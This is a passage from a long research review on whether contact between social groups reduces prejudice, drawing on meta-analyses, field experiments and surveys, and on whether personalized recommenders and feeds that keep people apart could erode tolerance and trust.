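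Researchers can also create a similar bias within a single study. For example, a team might measure ten outcomes and build its paper around the two that changed. This is a form of p-hacking, the search for an analysis that yields a significant result. Pre-registration makes this harder because researchers publicly record their main outcomes before they see the results, so readers can check whether the paper reports them.

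### The pre-registered experiments

Lowe, an economist, searched three study registries instead of journals. Among 2,483 entries registered by the end of 2023, he found 53 experiments that randomly assigned people to contact between real social groups. He could get results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only effects on the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. The 12 missing experiments may include some with disappointing results, so this method probably doesn't remove all the bias, but he found no sign that the less precise studies had larger effects.

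In 25 experiments, Lowe could isolate the effect of contact itself, for example by comparing people on mixed sports teams with people on single-group teams. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. In 22 experiments, he could compare people in a program that included contact with people who got nothing, and the average effect was 0.13 standard deviations. These programs often combined contact with something else, such as job training.

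If half of a town's residents would accept a neighbor from another group, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no answer is 50 percentage points. Contact with an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, or 4 points, would raise that share to 54%.

Effects vary widely around the average. For a new experiment on contact alone, Lowe's model gives a 95% chance that the true effect will lie between about −0.2 and 0.35. In the same town, between 40% and about 67% of residents would then accept the neighbor. He expects about three in four programs to have a positive effect. Effects can also differ within a program. In Lebanon, a 12-week program for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers made those in mixed classes less prejudiced, but also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture.

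The 14 in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had a slightly smaller effect than the rest, and longer contact was not associated with larger effects. Effects were about 0.25 larger in the seven online experiments than in the in-person ones.

Comparing separate experiments is a weak way to test one of Allport's conditions, because the experiments also differ in many other ways. Researchers who varied a condition within one experiment usually found that it helped. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival parties for a ten-minute task. Some were told that both partners' answers would count equally toward a reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of the equal version lasted. In a factory in West Bengal, Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to mixed or all-Hindu teams. Mixing improved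 the Hindus' attitudes only where the work required constant coordination, which was also where mixing lowered output. Allport's conditions therefore probably help, but they don't guarantee a large effect.

### Which kinds of contact did better

The newest review, *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), combined 209 outcomes from 61 papers on in-person contact, including unregistered experiments, and found an average effect of 0.29. This fell to 0.24 after a correction for publication bias and to 0.17 after a deliberately cautious correction for p-hacking. Registered experiments averaged 0.15 and unregistered ones 0.38.

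The two reviews therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Clochard's 0.15 for registered experiments is close to Lowe's 0.13 for bundled programs, and Clochard pooled bundled programs with contact alone. The estimates also depend on how reviewers choose outcomes. Lowe applied his stricter rules to 13 experiments that an earlier version of Clochard's review had also covered and got 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12. It is probably reasonable to expect a new program to have an effect between 0.08 and 0.15.

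Clochard's larger collection is more useful for comparing kinds of contact:

| Type of contact | Papers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 19 | 0.45 |
| Roommates | 7 | 0.33 |
| Cooperative games | 8 | 0.28 |
| Neighbors | 3 | 0.27 |
| Army units | 5 | 0.16 |
| Sports | 2 | 0.14 |
| Classmates | 10 | 0.09 |
| Other | 7 | 0.16 |

The average effect was clearly different from zero only for discussions, roommates and games. University students and young adults responded more (0.42) than adults in general (0.16). The length of the contact made no clear difference, and the effect did not seem to fade with time, although researchers may be more likely to follow up months later when the first results were good.

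Discussions may reduce prejudice because of what people discuss. In Florida, Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to people's doors for conversations of about ten minutes. Some canvassers asked residents to consider things from a transgender person's point of view, and others talked about recycling. The researchers independently varied whether the canvasser was transgender. The conversations about transgender people's point of view increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4. According to Lowe's reanalysis, meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 at the first follow-up and nothing detectable later. Later experiments found effects of the conversation about half as large, but the topic still mattered far more than whether the canvasser was transgender.

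Clochard also asked online participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each experiment met Allport's conditions. In nearly all the papers, the researchers claim to have met at least one condition, but no experiment scored 100 on any of them. Experiments with higher scores for common goals had smaller effects. This seems to count against Allport's theory, though every experiment scored between 43 and 86, so the ratings can't show what happens when people have no common goal at all. Clochard warns that testing so many characteristics will produce some patterns by chance. The best combination of them explained less than 30% of the variation in effects.

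Three experiments with more intensive contact than most help to explain why the averages are so low.

### Football teams in Iraq

In 2014 the extremist group ISIS drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped. Salma Mousa (2020) describes an attempt to repair relations through football in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*. She recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two cities and told them that each would get three extra players, who might or might not be Christian. A random half received Muslims and the rest received more Christians. All the newcomers, like the teams, had fled ISIS, and the Muslims and Christians among them were about equally skilled and played about as many minutes. The leagues lasted two months and local Christian leaders backed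 them, so they came close to meeting all of Allport's conditions.

At first, some Christian players told the organizers that Muslims would ruin the league. By mid-season, according to FORRT, Christian players were pooling money for the taxi fares of Muslim teammates who lived in a distant camp.

Mousa found that Christians who had played with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship award, and 13 points more likely to say they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week. This was partly because teams stayed together, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited new Muslim players.

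She found no detectable difference in how players from mixed teams and other players behaved off the pitch. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and the restaurant's manager kept the vouchers that players used. She also invited players and their families to a mixed evening of dinner and dancing, and let players give their $1 survey payment either to a church or to an organization that helps both religions. Players from mixed teams were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors and blamed Muslims just as much for what Christians had suffered, but they agreed more that Iraq's religious and ethnic divisions are arbitrary.

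Mousa's experiment had a few hundred players at most, too few to detect an effect as small as Lowe's 0.08, so it can't rule out a modest change. But the contrast between the two sets of results is too large for sample size alone to explain. Lowe estimates that the players had about 28 hours of contact, more than people from different groups usually have on a city street, and they still treated Muslim strangers much as they had before.

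### Cricket teams in India

Lowe ran a similar experiment across castes with 1,261 young men in India. He assigned some to cricket teams of their own caste, some to mixed teams and some to no team. He also assigned opponents at random, so that some men met other castes mainly as teammates and others mainly as rivals. Each player had about seven and a half hours of contact.

After playing in Lowe's experiment, the men chose players for a future match. Those whose teammates had all come from other castes picked about 50% more other-caste players than men from single-caste teams did. Playing against other castes seemed to have a negative effect, though Lowe could not estimate it precisely. These results support Allport's claim that contact works better when groups share a goal. Cooperation mattered less than Allport expected, since contact worked about as well when Lowe paid players for their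 own performance as when he paid them for their team's.

The benefits spread further than in Iraq. Men on mixed teams also traded and made friends with participants from other castes who had not been their teammates, although these effects were weaker. But these men were from the same village network, and Lowe doesn't claim that attitudes toward other castes in general improved.

### Army rooms in Norway

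Norwegian recruits who share a room for eight weeks of boot camp have more contact with another group than most civilians ever will. Lowe counts it as 1,344 hours, including sleep. The recruits hold the same rank, need one another to finish their tasks and live under officers who enforce the arrangement.

Finseraas and Kotsadam (2017) studied 577 soldiers, some of whom the army had randomly placed in rooms with members of ethnic minorities. The soldiers with minority roommates came to think better of immigrants' work ethic. They did not change their views on whether immigrants should have less access to welfare, or on whether immigration makes Norway a better place to live. One reading is that they generalized only what they had seen, since eight weeks with a hardworking roommate gave them evidence about work ethic but little about welfare policy.

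Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) found that men who shared rooms with women during boot camp held more egalitarian views about gender at the end, but the difference had disappeared six months later. Under his strict rule, Lowe counts only the later result toward his average because the researchers had not registered the earlier one, so the average includes a real but temporary change as zero.

### The generalization problem

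Generalization occurs when a better attitude toward the people someone has met spreads to their whole group. The contact hypothesis relies on it, and so does the argument about personalization, because tolerance in a city depends on how people treat strangers.

Lowe found that, within the same experiments, effects on attitudes or behavior toward the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. Only about six experiments of each type measured both, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Clochard found no such gap, with average effects of 0.30 for whole groups and 0.23 for the people met. But only 11 of Clochard's 61 papers measured attitudes toward the people met, and most of the comparison is between different experiments. Lowe's comparison is fairer because it is within experiments, and it agrees with the results from Iraq.

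People may fail to generalize because they treat a likable teammate as an exception. Or they may be reasoning sensibly, since one friendly person is weak evidence about millions. If so, meeting many people should change beliefs about the group more than knowing one person well. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by having Hindus in India work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed more friendships and business ties. Only those who worked with six different partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behavior toward Muslims in general.

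This result gives some support to the idea that brief encounters with many people on busy sidewalks can reduce prejudice. But working together for a day involves much more contact than exchanging a nod.

### What contact theorists reply

Defenders of the older view argue that experiments miss the contact that matters most. FORRT notes that researchers can't randomly assign deep relationships that take years to form. Surveys can include people who have been friends for twenty years, but experiments usually study contact that lasts only an afternoon. On this view, the 0.43 from the correlational studies reflects a real effect that experiments are too short to detect.

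In West Bengal, Ghosh and colleagues sent Hindu and Muslim boys to two-week camps, and the friendships they made across religions were fully intact a year later. Attitudes and behavior also improved, by about 0.15 for Hindus and 0.10 for Muslims. Experiments may miss changes in a whole community, because they usually treat individuals and compare them with neighbors who may have been influenced too. Grady and colleagues avoided this problem in Nigeria by assigning whole communities. Ten communities had 18 months of joint committees, public forums and mediation between farmers and herders, and five did not. Attitudes improved in the ten communities, and herders there were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. The program also gave communities money for projects such as boreholes, so the improvements can't all be attributed to contact.

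The short length of most contact experiments probably doesn't explain why they find smaller effects than Pettigrew and Tropp's estimate of 0.43, because longer experiments mostly don't find bigger effects. Elwert and colleagues randomized seating plans in Hungarian schools, so that more than two thousand pupils spent several hundred hours beside an assigned classmate, and found no detectable effect on ethnic discrimination or friendship. Zhou and Lyall found that more than 300 hours of joint job training in Afghanistan had no effect on how locals saw migrants. Pettigrew and Tropp also claimed that better studies find larger effects, but the preregistered experiments have not supported this. Years of friendship might still reduce prejudice where months of proximity do not, but some of the 0.43 almost certainly comes from tolerant people choosing mixed company.

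The reply also does little to support critics of personalization. The more the benefit of contact depends on friendship, the less a city loses when strangers stop crossing paths in a square, unless friendships begin with those encounters.

### Time with one's own group

Most contact experiments compare people in mixed groups with people in single-group settings. A difference in prejudice between the two can arise because mixing reduces prejudice or because spending time only with one's own group increases it. Critics expect personalization software to separate people into such single-group settings.

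Lowe found five experiments that could isolate the effect of time with one's own group, because they also followed people who joined no group. On average, that time had an effect of 0.03 on relations with the other group (range of uncertainty −0.08 to 0.13), so there is no general sign that it makes people more prejudiced.

One worrying result comes from Nigeria, where Scacco and Warren gave young Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of vocational training in either mixed or single-religion classes. A month or so later, when the men divided money between themselves and others, those from single-religion classes favored their own religious group more than men who had received no training did. They gave more to both groups than the untrained men did, but the difference was larger for their own group.

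### An arranged hour

Half of the experiments in Lowe's review introduced each participant to one member of the other group, and the median length of contact was one hour. In nearly all of them, researchers picked the people and gave them something to do together. An experiment on Boston commuter trains, where strangers only shared a platform, is an exception. Most of the experiments therefore estimate the effect of contact under much more favorable conditions than those on a street or in a station.

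If an hour of arranged contact wins over about four people in a hundred, losing a couple of remarks about the weather each month would probably have a smaller effect. That might not hold if small exchanges add up over many years, which an hour-long experiment can't detect.

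## Brief encounters with strangers, prejudice and trust

In 2012 Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, paid Spanish speakers to wait for trains in mostly white suburbs of Boston, and surveyed the other passengers about immigration before and after. The passengers became less welcoming to immigrants, although Davutoğlu expects even brief contact to build tolerance. Nobody had to talk, so the experiment is much closer to the encounters that personalization might remove than a football league or a shared army room is.

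### Two strangers on a platform

Enos (2014), in *Causal Effect of Intergroup Contact on Exclusionary Attitudes*, ran an experiment at nine commuter rail stations in communities where on average 4.4% of residents were Hispanic. At each station he picked two rush-hour trains that ran close together in time and randomly chose one of them. A pair of Spanish speakers waited on the platform for that train every working day for two weeks, and passengers on the other train served as the comparison. The pair didn't know the purpose of the experiment and had no instructions about whether to talk to other passengers. Commuters tend to catch the same train each day, so the same people saw the pair repeatedly.

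Enos surveyed the passengers on whether immigration should rise or fall, whether illegal immigrants without criminal records should be able to stay, and whether English should be the national language. He asked a random half of them the same questions again after three days and the other half after ten.

In *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters*, Green reports that passengers who had shared the platform with the Spanish speakers gave more exclusionary answers to all three questions than the comparison passengers. The differences on immigration levels and on letting people stay were statistically significant. The difference on English was smaller, but most passengers already wanted it as the national language. The reaction was stronger among people who waited on the platform than in the whole sample, which included people who waited in their cars, as one would expect if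 the Spanish speakers caused the change. The passengers did not become more conservative in general.

After ten days, the passengers were still more exclusionary than the comparison group, but less so than after three days, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Testing exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants*. Enos thinks they were getting used to the newcomers. He said in Levis's Harvard Magazine article, *Unraveling “Racial Threat”* (2014), that the initial threat "can lead to improved attitudes over time".

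Enos observed a negative effect that shrank over time, but two weeks of data can't show whether another month would have brought it to zero, made it positive, or left it unchanged. The three-day and ten-day answers also come from different people. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but with only nine pairs of trains, some of the gap could be due to chance.

Enos added strangers to places where people like them were rare, so the experiment is a better guide to what would happen if a platform deliberately sent people into such places than if a recommender separated groups. Sending people there might provoke some hostility at first. A recommender that separated groups would remove people the others were used to seeing, which the experiment didn't test. If passengers reacted to novelty, removing familiar faces need not make anyone more welcoming, so the experiment is weak evidence for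 separate spaces.

Opinions about immigration are also not quite the same as tolerance, since a commuter can want fewer immigrants in the country and still be happy to share a train with them.

*Exposure to Ethnic Minorities Changes Attitudes to Them* followed a general sample of people in the Netherlands over a longer period and matched their answers to data on where refugees lived. People who had lived in the same neighborhood as refugees for long enough became more positive. People whose municipality hosted refugees, but not near their homes, became more negative. The improvement was greatest among the kinds of people likely to meet refugees personally.

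These results suggest that people's attitudes toward a group may harden when they know it is around but have no contact with its members, and soften when they live beside them for a while. If so, software that kept groups apart within the same city could leave people aware of other groups without getting to know their members. This inference rests on two quite different studies, one of them about refugees, who attract unusually strong feelings.

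### Comparing people and following one person

Researchers have much more data on ordinary contact than these two studies provide, but most of it comes from surveys, which they can use to answer two different questions.

Suppose Anna usually has eight conversations a week with members of ethnic minorities and scores 20 on a 100-point scale of prejudice, while Mark usually has two and scores 40. More contact goes with less prejudice here, perhaps because the conversations made Anna tolerant, or perhaps because she was already tolerant and moved to a mixed neighborhood. To find out, a researcher could follow Mark and check whether his score falls below 40 the week after he happens to have five conversations. If it stays at 40 however many conversations he has had that week, the gap between him and Anna probably comes from something more lasting than his latest conversations.

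Psychologists call the gap between Anna and Mark a between-person difference and a change in Mark a within-person effect. The argument about personalization depends on a within-person effect, because it predicts that Mark will become less tolerant if software takes away his conversations.

In *Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact*, Shulman, Meleady and colleagues looked for this effect over short periods, reasoning that earlier surveys, often a year apart, might have missed it. They recruited three groups of about 1,000 White British people and surveyed each group five times, one group daily, one weekly and one monthly. Each time, participants reported how many interactions they had had with ethnic minority people since the last survey (up to "10 or more"), how many of these were good or bad, and how warmly they felt toward ethnic minorities on a scale from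 0 to 100.

In all three groups, people who generally had more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of −0.19. But when someone had more contact than usual, their prejudice at the next survey was no different from usual. This was true at all twelve points the researchers checked. Of 24 further tests that separated good contact from bad, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. The amount of contact people had did vary, especially from day to day, so the null result isn't simply due to a lack of variation.

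The data don't rule out effects too small to detect. In the first interval of the weekly survey, one extra interaction was associated with a change in prejudice the following week of between a 0.4-point fall and a 0.5-point rise. A fall of 0.1 points would be too small for the survey to detect. But if that were the true effect and it never faded, someone who lost two cross-group exchanges a month would be 2.4 points more prejudiced after a year, which would matter. Nobody has shown that such small effects exist or last. Shulman and colleagues think contact might still work through gradual accumulation, or through major events such as a year abroad.

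### Why older surveys disagreed

Earlier researchers found that contact predicted later attitudes, seemingly because of the statistical model they used. Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, reran the analysis on 31 datasets from 21 published studies, covering 33,348 people.

The conventional model tests whether people who report more contact in one survey have warmer attitudes in the next, after adjusting for their attitudes in the first. The adjustment doesn't fully remove the influence of people's long-standing views, because a single survey answer measures those views only roughly, so the model doesn't isolate change. Mark's low contact in the first year still reflects what sort of person he is, so it helps predict his answer in the second year even if contact has no effect on him.

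Friehs and colleagues found a small positive effect of about 0.05 with the conventional model. The effect fell to 0.008 (uncertainty range −0.006 to 0.021) with a model that sets aside each person's usual level of contact and usual attitude. The correlation between people was 0.31. Another model, which adjusts for all the earlier surveys instead of just the last one, gave an effect of 0.02, also indistinguishable from zero. Many of the datasets counted friendships with members of other groups, so the result covers more than small talk.

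The stricter model can miss the effects of earlier contact. If twenty years in a mixed neighborhood made Anna tolerant before the first survey, the model treats her tolerance as part of the stable difference between her and Mark. Only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough to have a good chance of detecting the small effects usual in this field, although pooling them helps. Friehs and colleagues don't think their work refutes contact theory, since most of their data describe people whose contact was habitual and barely changing.

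In *Stable profiles of contact and prejudice* (2025), O'Donnell, Friehs and colleagues used existing surveys of more than 22,000 people, covering adults in New Zealand and Germany and adolescents in the Netherlands. They sorted people into classes by how their contact with other groups and their attitudes toward them changed over periods of up to five years. Some classes had a lot of contact and some had little, but few people moved much in either direction. Across 14 combinations of groups, the researchers never found a class in which contact rose while attitudes went from negative to positive. In one of the four studies, they found classes in which contact rose and attitudes improved, both very slightly.

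In the University of Queensland's *Everyday encounters not enough to soften prejudice* (2025), O'Donnell said that efforts to promote social cohesion through contact "will likely fail". The data don't support so strong a claim. If hardly anybody's contact changed, the surveys could show little about the effect of a change, and experiments on arranged contact show a small benefit on average. He also suggested that filtered feeds and the news may now affect attitudes more than personal experience does, but the study didn't test this.

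People seem to settle into a level of contact and keep to it, so if software lowered that level, the change could last for years. Because contact levels are stable, the surveys also provide little evidence about what would happen after such a change.

### When contact changes a lot

Some people go through abrupt changes. In *Contact Ruptures*, Meleady, Shulman and colleagues followed 429 British students through their first year at university and 373 students through a year abroad, using four surveys, the first covering the months before the move.

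In both groups, contact with people of other nationalities jumped after the move and stayed higher. Attitudes did not improve on average, and the first-year students became slightly cooler toward international students. But changes in attitude were more favorable among students whose good contact rose more, and less favorable among those whose bad contact rose more.

The students also reported close, meaningful contact and casual, superficial contact separately. Those whose close contact increased most also had the attitudes that warmed most. Changes in casual contact had no detectable link with changes in attitude in either group, including the students abroad, whose casual contact clearly increased.

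This counts against the claim that brief encounters build tolerance, since casual contact is what a city loses when strangers stop crossing paths. But the students weren't randomly assigned, and their attitudes could have affected how much contact they had, because students who come to like the host country will probably make more friends there. Casual contact might also lead to close contact.

The main evidence on the other side comes from researchers who question people soon after they meet someone from another group. *Need Fulfillment During Intergroup Contact* reports three studies in which participants' attitudes toward another group were 2.5 to 5.6 points more positive when they had just interacted with one of its members. Shulman and colleagues found no such difference a day later. Both results could be right if a pleasant conversation improves people's opinions for only a few hours.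 Alternatively, people in a good mood may be both more talkative and more generous in their answers.

### Counties where people mix more

*Contact in Everyday Environments* combines attitude data from 1.3 million Americans with information about their counties. Counties whose neighborhoods offered more opportunity for contact had lower implicit racial bias (the automatic associations people make with racial groups, as opposed to the opinions they state). The researchers also used GPS data from 9.6 million people and found lower bias in counties where rich and poor people were less separated in daily life. They take this as a sign that even superficial contact reduces bias.

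It is the largest study to link ordinary co-presence to racial attitudes, but it compares places, so it has the Anna and Mark problem on a bigger scale. Tolerant people may move to mixed counties, and a university or a strong job market may attract both a varied population and people with low bias. The GPS measure describes mixing between income groups, so it can stand in for racial mixing only as far as race and income overlap. A county where rich and poor white people eat at the same diners would score well on it. An earlier version, *Linking Socioeconomic Segregation to Racial Bias Using Geospatial Mobility Data*, reported the GPS result for White individuals.

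Explicit bias, the kind people openly admit, seems to take more than brief encounters to reduce. Axt writes in *Intergroup Contact and Explicit and Implicit Biases* that past researchers have mostly linked contact to lower explicit bias only where contact meant actual, sustained interaction. Tolerance is probably closer to explicit attitudes than to split-second associations.

The county results are still consistent with brief encounters adding up over decades, a possibility the short surveys can't rule out.

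### Unpleasant encounters

The contact discussed so far has mostly been good or neutral. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) pooled 936 results from 238 samples, with about 153,000 participants. Bad contact was linked to higher prejudice more strongly than good contact was linked to lower prejudice. The difference was particularly large when people could choose whether to have contact and wanted to avoid it. It was also larger in informal settings with people the participants weren't close to, among participants who were already prejudiced, and when the other group was poor or stigmatized. Encounters on a city street often meet several of these conditions.

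In their explanation, someone who has a good experience with a member of another group tends to seek more contact, and ends up with a varied and fairly accurate picture of the group. Someone who has a bad experience stays away, so nothing corrects the first impression. This can happen even if people don't dwell on bad experiences.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If four out of five encounters with a group are pleasant, people who can't avoid the group and meet ten of its members will mostly form about the right impression. If people instead avoid the group after their first unpleasant encounter, one in five will have a bad first meeting and go on believing the group is entirely unpleasant. Others will last longer, and about one in ten will get through all ten meetings without trouble. The share of encounters that each person remembers as pleasant will average 61%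 instead of 80%, although the group's behavior is the same and everyone counts good and bad meetings equally.

Recommenders make it easier to give up in this way. If one rude customer spoils a user's evening in a bar and the user never returns, an algorithm trained on past visits will stop suggesting the bar and may stop suggesting similar ones. Its data don't show why the user didn't return, so it steers the user away from everyone who drinks there.

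Marinucci, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Desegregating spaces*, found signs of the positive side of this loop among teenagers in Belfast and Bradford, two divided UK cities. The teenagers logged each conversation on a phone that also tracked where they went over the following days. In both cities, better contact with members of another group was followed by more visits to areas where that group lived. In Bradford, being in a mixed district made cross-group conversations more likely but no better, and in Belfast it was associated with more anxiety during those conversations. With 15 participants in Belfast and 30 in Bradford, these results are only suggestive.

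### How often encounters go badly

A bad encounter can have a stronger effect than a good one, but bad contact can still have less effect overall if it is rare. Schäfer, Kauff and colleagues (2021), in *Does negative contact undermine attempts to improve intergroup relations?*, reviewed the research and found that good contact outnumbered bad in almost every sample, including refugees in Germany and Jewish and Arab residents of mixed neighborhoods in Israel. The only two exceptions they knew of were Flemish police officers' reports of contact with immigrants and Bulgarians' reports of contact with Roma.

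They also report a 13-day diary study of 780 White and 605 Asian people in ethnically mixed parts of Britain. Participants described 3,601 good experiences with the other group and 531 bad ones, a ratio of nearly seven to one. About two-thirds of the good experiences involved small talk, including brief greetings, while more than half of the bad ones were threats or insults. The typical bad encounter was therefore more intense than the typical good one, which may partly explain why bad contact is more strongly linked with prejudice.

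When participants mentioned where an encounter happened, the balance varied a good deal:

| Place | Good encounters | Bad encounters | Good for each bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and eating out | 666 | 43 | 15 |
| Work | 568 | 50 | 11 |
| Public places such as parks and buses | 244 | 58 | 4 |

If one insult did as much harm as five friendly greetings did good, encounters in shops and restaurants would still improve attitudes overall, but those in parks and on buses would not. Nobody knows the real ratio. The diaries also miss encounters that people already avoided. Someone who stopped using the bus after being insulted on it would have had no bus encounters to report.

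Recommenders have the most influence on visits to shops and restaurants, because people choose among competing venues. Parks and buses, which people usually have in mind when they talk about public space, had the worst record in the diaries. Knipprath, Crul and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Space and Social Cognition*, argue that such a difference is to be expected. People in a metro station don't depend on each other, so their meetings are fleeting and leave existing opinions unchanged or sometimes confirm them. In a neighborhood café, library or community center, people see each other repeatedly and have some reason to cooperate. Such places are also more selective, through their prices, dress codes or target customers, so the places where contact may do the most good are easier to divide between groups.

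Judging by the diaries, software that reduced cross-group encounters indiscriminately would mostly remove pleasant ones. Software that helped people avoid only hostile encounters might improve their attitudes, besides sparing them insults. But most tools can only help users avoid places or types of people, so someone who uses them after one bad experience also misses later, better encounters that might have changed their mind.

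It is uncertain whether bad contact has a stronger effect than good contact. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that some individual studies found a stronger effect for bad contact and others for good contact. In their larger review, Paolini and colleagues found that bad contact had the stronger effect, but their evidence is mostly associations, and prejudiced people may have more unpleasant encounters because they are unpleasant themselves. Friehs and colleagues compared different people and found associations of about the same size for good and bad contact. When they looked at changes within the same person, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

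### Diversity and social trust

Critics also expect separation to damage social trust, which conflicts with the best-known finding on the subject. In *E Pluribus Unum* (2007), the political scientist Robert Putnam analyzed a survey of about 30,000 Americans and reported that people in more ethnically diverse communities trusted others less, even members of their own group. Putnam described them as hunkering down. He thought this was a short-term reaction, and that successful immigrant societies eventually develop broader identities.

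Dozens of researchers tested the claim in other countries. Peter Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Kim Sønderskov combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (2020). They found that diversity goes with slightly lower trust. After each study's adjustments for other factors, the average correlation was about −0.03, which accounts for less than a thousandth of the differences in trust between people. The link was stronger for trust in neighbors, the kind Jacobs wrote about, and when researchers measured diversity close to people's homes.

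The tiny negative average link between diversity and trust doesn't mean that separating groups would raise trust. These studies measure who lives in an area, and groups in a diverse city may never meet. The political scientist Eric Uslaner argued in *Segregation and Mistrust* (2012) that segregation lowers trust, and that researchers had confused it with diversity because the most diverse American cities are often the most segregated. If he is right, software that separated people further would lower trust. But the average also gives little support to the hope that simply having more kinds of people around makes residents more trusting.

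In *When Does Diversity Erode Trust?* (2008), Dietlind Stolle, Stuart Soroka and Richard Johnston found that diversity in the United States and Canada had a weaker link with distrust among people who regularly talked with their neighbors. Marinucci and colleagues cite similar work by Schmid and colleagues, in which people in mixed neighborhoods had more good contact with other ethnic groups and trusted their neighbors more as a result. This contact is called a buffer because it appears to reduce the effect of diversity on trust.

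*Ethnic Diversity, Inter-group Attitudes and Countervailing Pathways* helps to explain why the average is so close to zero. The study covered British neighborhoods and workplaces and sorted contact by how much people enjoyed it. A diverse area gives people more chances for both enjoyable and unenjoyable contact, which pull attitudes toward other groups in opposite directions. The study measured attitudes rather than trust, but the same reasoning applies. The results were similar whether local diversity was measured by residents' own estimates or by official figures.

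The evidence for the buffer has the same weakness as most evidence on ordinary contact, because people who chat with their neighbors are probably more trusting to start with. But if the buffer is real, a town could stay as mixed as before and still lose trust when neighbors stopped talking. Delivery apps or headphones could end those conversations even if nobody sorted residents by group.

### Experiments on talking to strangers

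Psychologists have tested what people gain from conversations with strangers, though usually without asking which groups the strangers belong to. For *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked commuters on Chicago trains and buses to talk to a stranger, to sit alone, or to do whatever they normally did. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, asked to imagine following these instructions, predicted that talking would be the least pleasant.

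Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn found something similar in a coffee shop in the same year. Customers who had a friendly exchange with the barista left in a better mood and with a stronger sense of belonging than customers who were told to be as efficient as possible. In a later experiment, Sandstrom and two colleagues had people approach and talk to strangers every day for a week as part of a scavenger hunt. By the end, they were less worried about rejection and more confident that they could hold a conversation than people who had only observed strangers.

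These experiments partly support Jacobs's view, since small exchanges do seem to improve daily life. They also suggest a problem with personalization that has little to do with groups. If commuters wrongly expect to dislike talking to strangers, they will choose quiet carriages, self-checkout and noise-canceling headphones, and a system that learns from their choices will offer them fewer chances to talk. Their satisfaction ratings might never show what they had missed.

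People may be more wrong about how an encounter will go when the other person belongs to a different social group. Robyn Mallett, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found in 2008 that people expected interactions with members of other groups to go worse than they actually did, partly because they overlooked what they had in common.

None of this establishes an effect on tolerance or trust. Epley and Schroeder measured how pleasant the journey was, and someone can enjoy a chat with a stranger of another religion without thinking differently about that religion. Much the same happened with Mousa's footballers in Iraq and their teammates. A useful next experiment would combine Enos's design with Epley and Schroeder's. Researchers could place strangers from another group on a platform, have some start conversations while others only waited, and survey the passengers for months instead of days.

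## What personalized feeds did to exposure online

Researchers have changed what thousands of people see in personalized feeds and measured the effect on their attitudes. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with an app that recommends places, so feeds are the closest well-tested case of software that might keep people apart.

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. He told The Marginalian (2011) that it meant "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalized services build separately for each user. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *The Filter Bubble*, he described two people he knew who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got information about the environmental consequences and the other got investment advice.

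The hypothesis combines three questions that can have different answers:

- Do feeds narrow what people see, compared with what they would see otherwise?
- Do people's own choices narrow it as much, or more?
- Does a narrower range of material change what people think of those on the other side?

Most of the research is about American politics, where the groups are parties or ideological camps. Its usual measure of attitudes is affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing party and its supporters. This is fairly close to low tolerance but is not the same as prejudice against an ethnic or religious group.

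### News sites and neighbors

In an early study, *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the political mix of the audiences of American news websites with that of other media and of people's own acquaintances. The website data came from a commercial panel in 2009, and the data on acquaintances came from a 2006 survey that asked 1,347 people how many of their relatives, neighbors and colleagues they were fairly certain were strongly liberal or strongly conservative.

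The isolation index is the share of conservatives among the people the average conservative encounters, minus the same share for the average liberal. Online, the average conservative used news sites where 60.6% of the visitors who were either conservative or liberal were conservative. The average liberal used sites where 53.1% were, so the index was 7.5 points. It would be 0 if both groups used the same sites and 100 if they shared none.

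| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| People picked at random from the same county | 5.9 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| People picked at random from the same zip code | 9.4 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Colleagues | 16.8 |
| Neighbors | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Sunstein had expected people to come across diverse views at work and in parks, and feared that the internet would crowd out these encounters. The random matches in the table are more like these brief encounters than trusted friends are, and they were about as mixed as online news, slightly more so within a county and slightly less within a zip code. Online news was much more mixed than the people Americans knew, but this is weak evidence against his argument because trusted friends are a poor guide to the strangers in a park.

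The figures for acquaintances are also shaky. In an appendix, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) recalculated them from how mixed each respondent's colleagues were, leaving out the respondent. The index for workplaces fell from 16.8 to 9.1, not much above the index for online news, while the index for neighborhoods stayed at about 19.

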